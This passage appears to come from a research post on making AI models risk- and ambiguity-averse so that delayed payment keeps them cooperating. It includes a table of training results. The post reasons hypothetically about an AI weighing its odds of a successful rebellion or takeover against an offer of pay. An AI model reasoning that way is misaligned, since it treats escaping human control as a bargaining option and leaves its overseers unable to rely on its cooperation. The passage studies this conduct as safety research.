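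An impatient AI would be harder to motivate with delayed payment for work that people can't evaluate yet. In Thornley and MacAskill's example, an AI that discounts the future by 10% a year would do honest alignment research now for about $633 paid in five years, and one with a steeper discount would want more. But an AI that cared less about the future might be less interested in a long plan to take over.

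### From known odds to unknown odds

None of these methods targets ambiguity aversion. With α at 0.01, an AI values a 50% chance of $100 at about $38, and it values a bet on Ellsberg's unknown urn at the same amount if it has no reason to expect more red balls than black. CVaR also gives the two bets equal value. Training could therefore instil either form of risk aversion perfectly and still leave the model indifferent between the known and unknown urns. Changing a model's risk aversion would not necessarily change its ambiguity aversion either, since Kocher and colleagues found no significant correlation between the two in people.

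The closest test replaces numerical odds with words such as "likely" and "unlikely". The table shows how often each model made the CARA choice on the test's 64 questions.

| Model | Before training | After character training | After training on example answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 70% | 100% | 91% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 19% | 97% | 67% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 86% | 95% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 97% | 100% | 92% |

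The learned caution clearly persists without exact numbers, although the Gemma models had little room to improve. But Dhoot and colleagues treat words such as "likely" as a change of format and don't use them to measure attitudes to ambiguity. In their description of the character, they tell the model to turn such words into numbers before calculating, which makes the choice one of ordinary risk. To test for ambiguity aversion, they would have to find out what number the model assigns to "likely", then offer it a choice between an "exactly 70%" chance and a "likely" chance of the same prize.

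Forethought doesn't ask for ambiguity aversion either. Its ideal AI maximises expected utility using its own estimates of the odds, as Savage's theory requires. One of its suggested training methods would pay out real winnings from gambles and sometimes leave the AI to estimate the chances, but the purpose is to make the risk aversion more general. Training a chosen degree of ambiguity aversion would also be harder than training a chosen degree of risk aversion. A trainer can work out the CARA choice from the stated odds, but an ambiguity-averse choice depends on which odds the AI should regard as possible, and someone would have to specify those for every question.

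Ambiguity aversion could still affect whether the payments work, because in practice nobody would know the AI's chance of winning or of being paid. An AI with α at 0.01 that also follows the maxmin rule might think its chance of a successful rebellion is anywhere from 40% to 60%, and be sure that its chance of being paid is 51%. It would then act as if rebellion had a 40% chance of success, and would cooperate for about $154 instead of $394. But if people have never paid an AI before, it might put the chance of payment anywhere from 31% to 71%. It would then compare a 31% chance of payment with a 40% chance of winning, and no offer would be large enough. An ambiguity-averse AI would be cheaper to pay than a neutral one only if it knew more about its employer's reliability than about its chance of winning.
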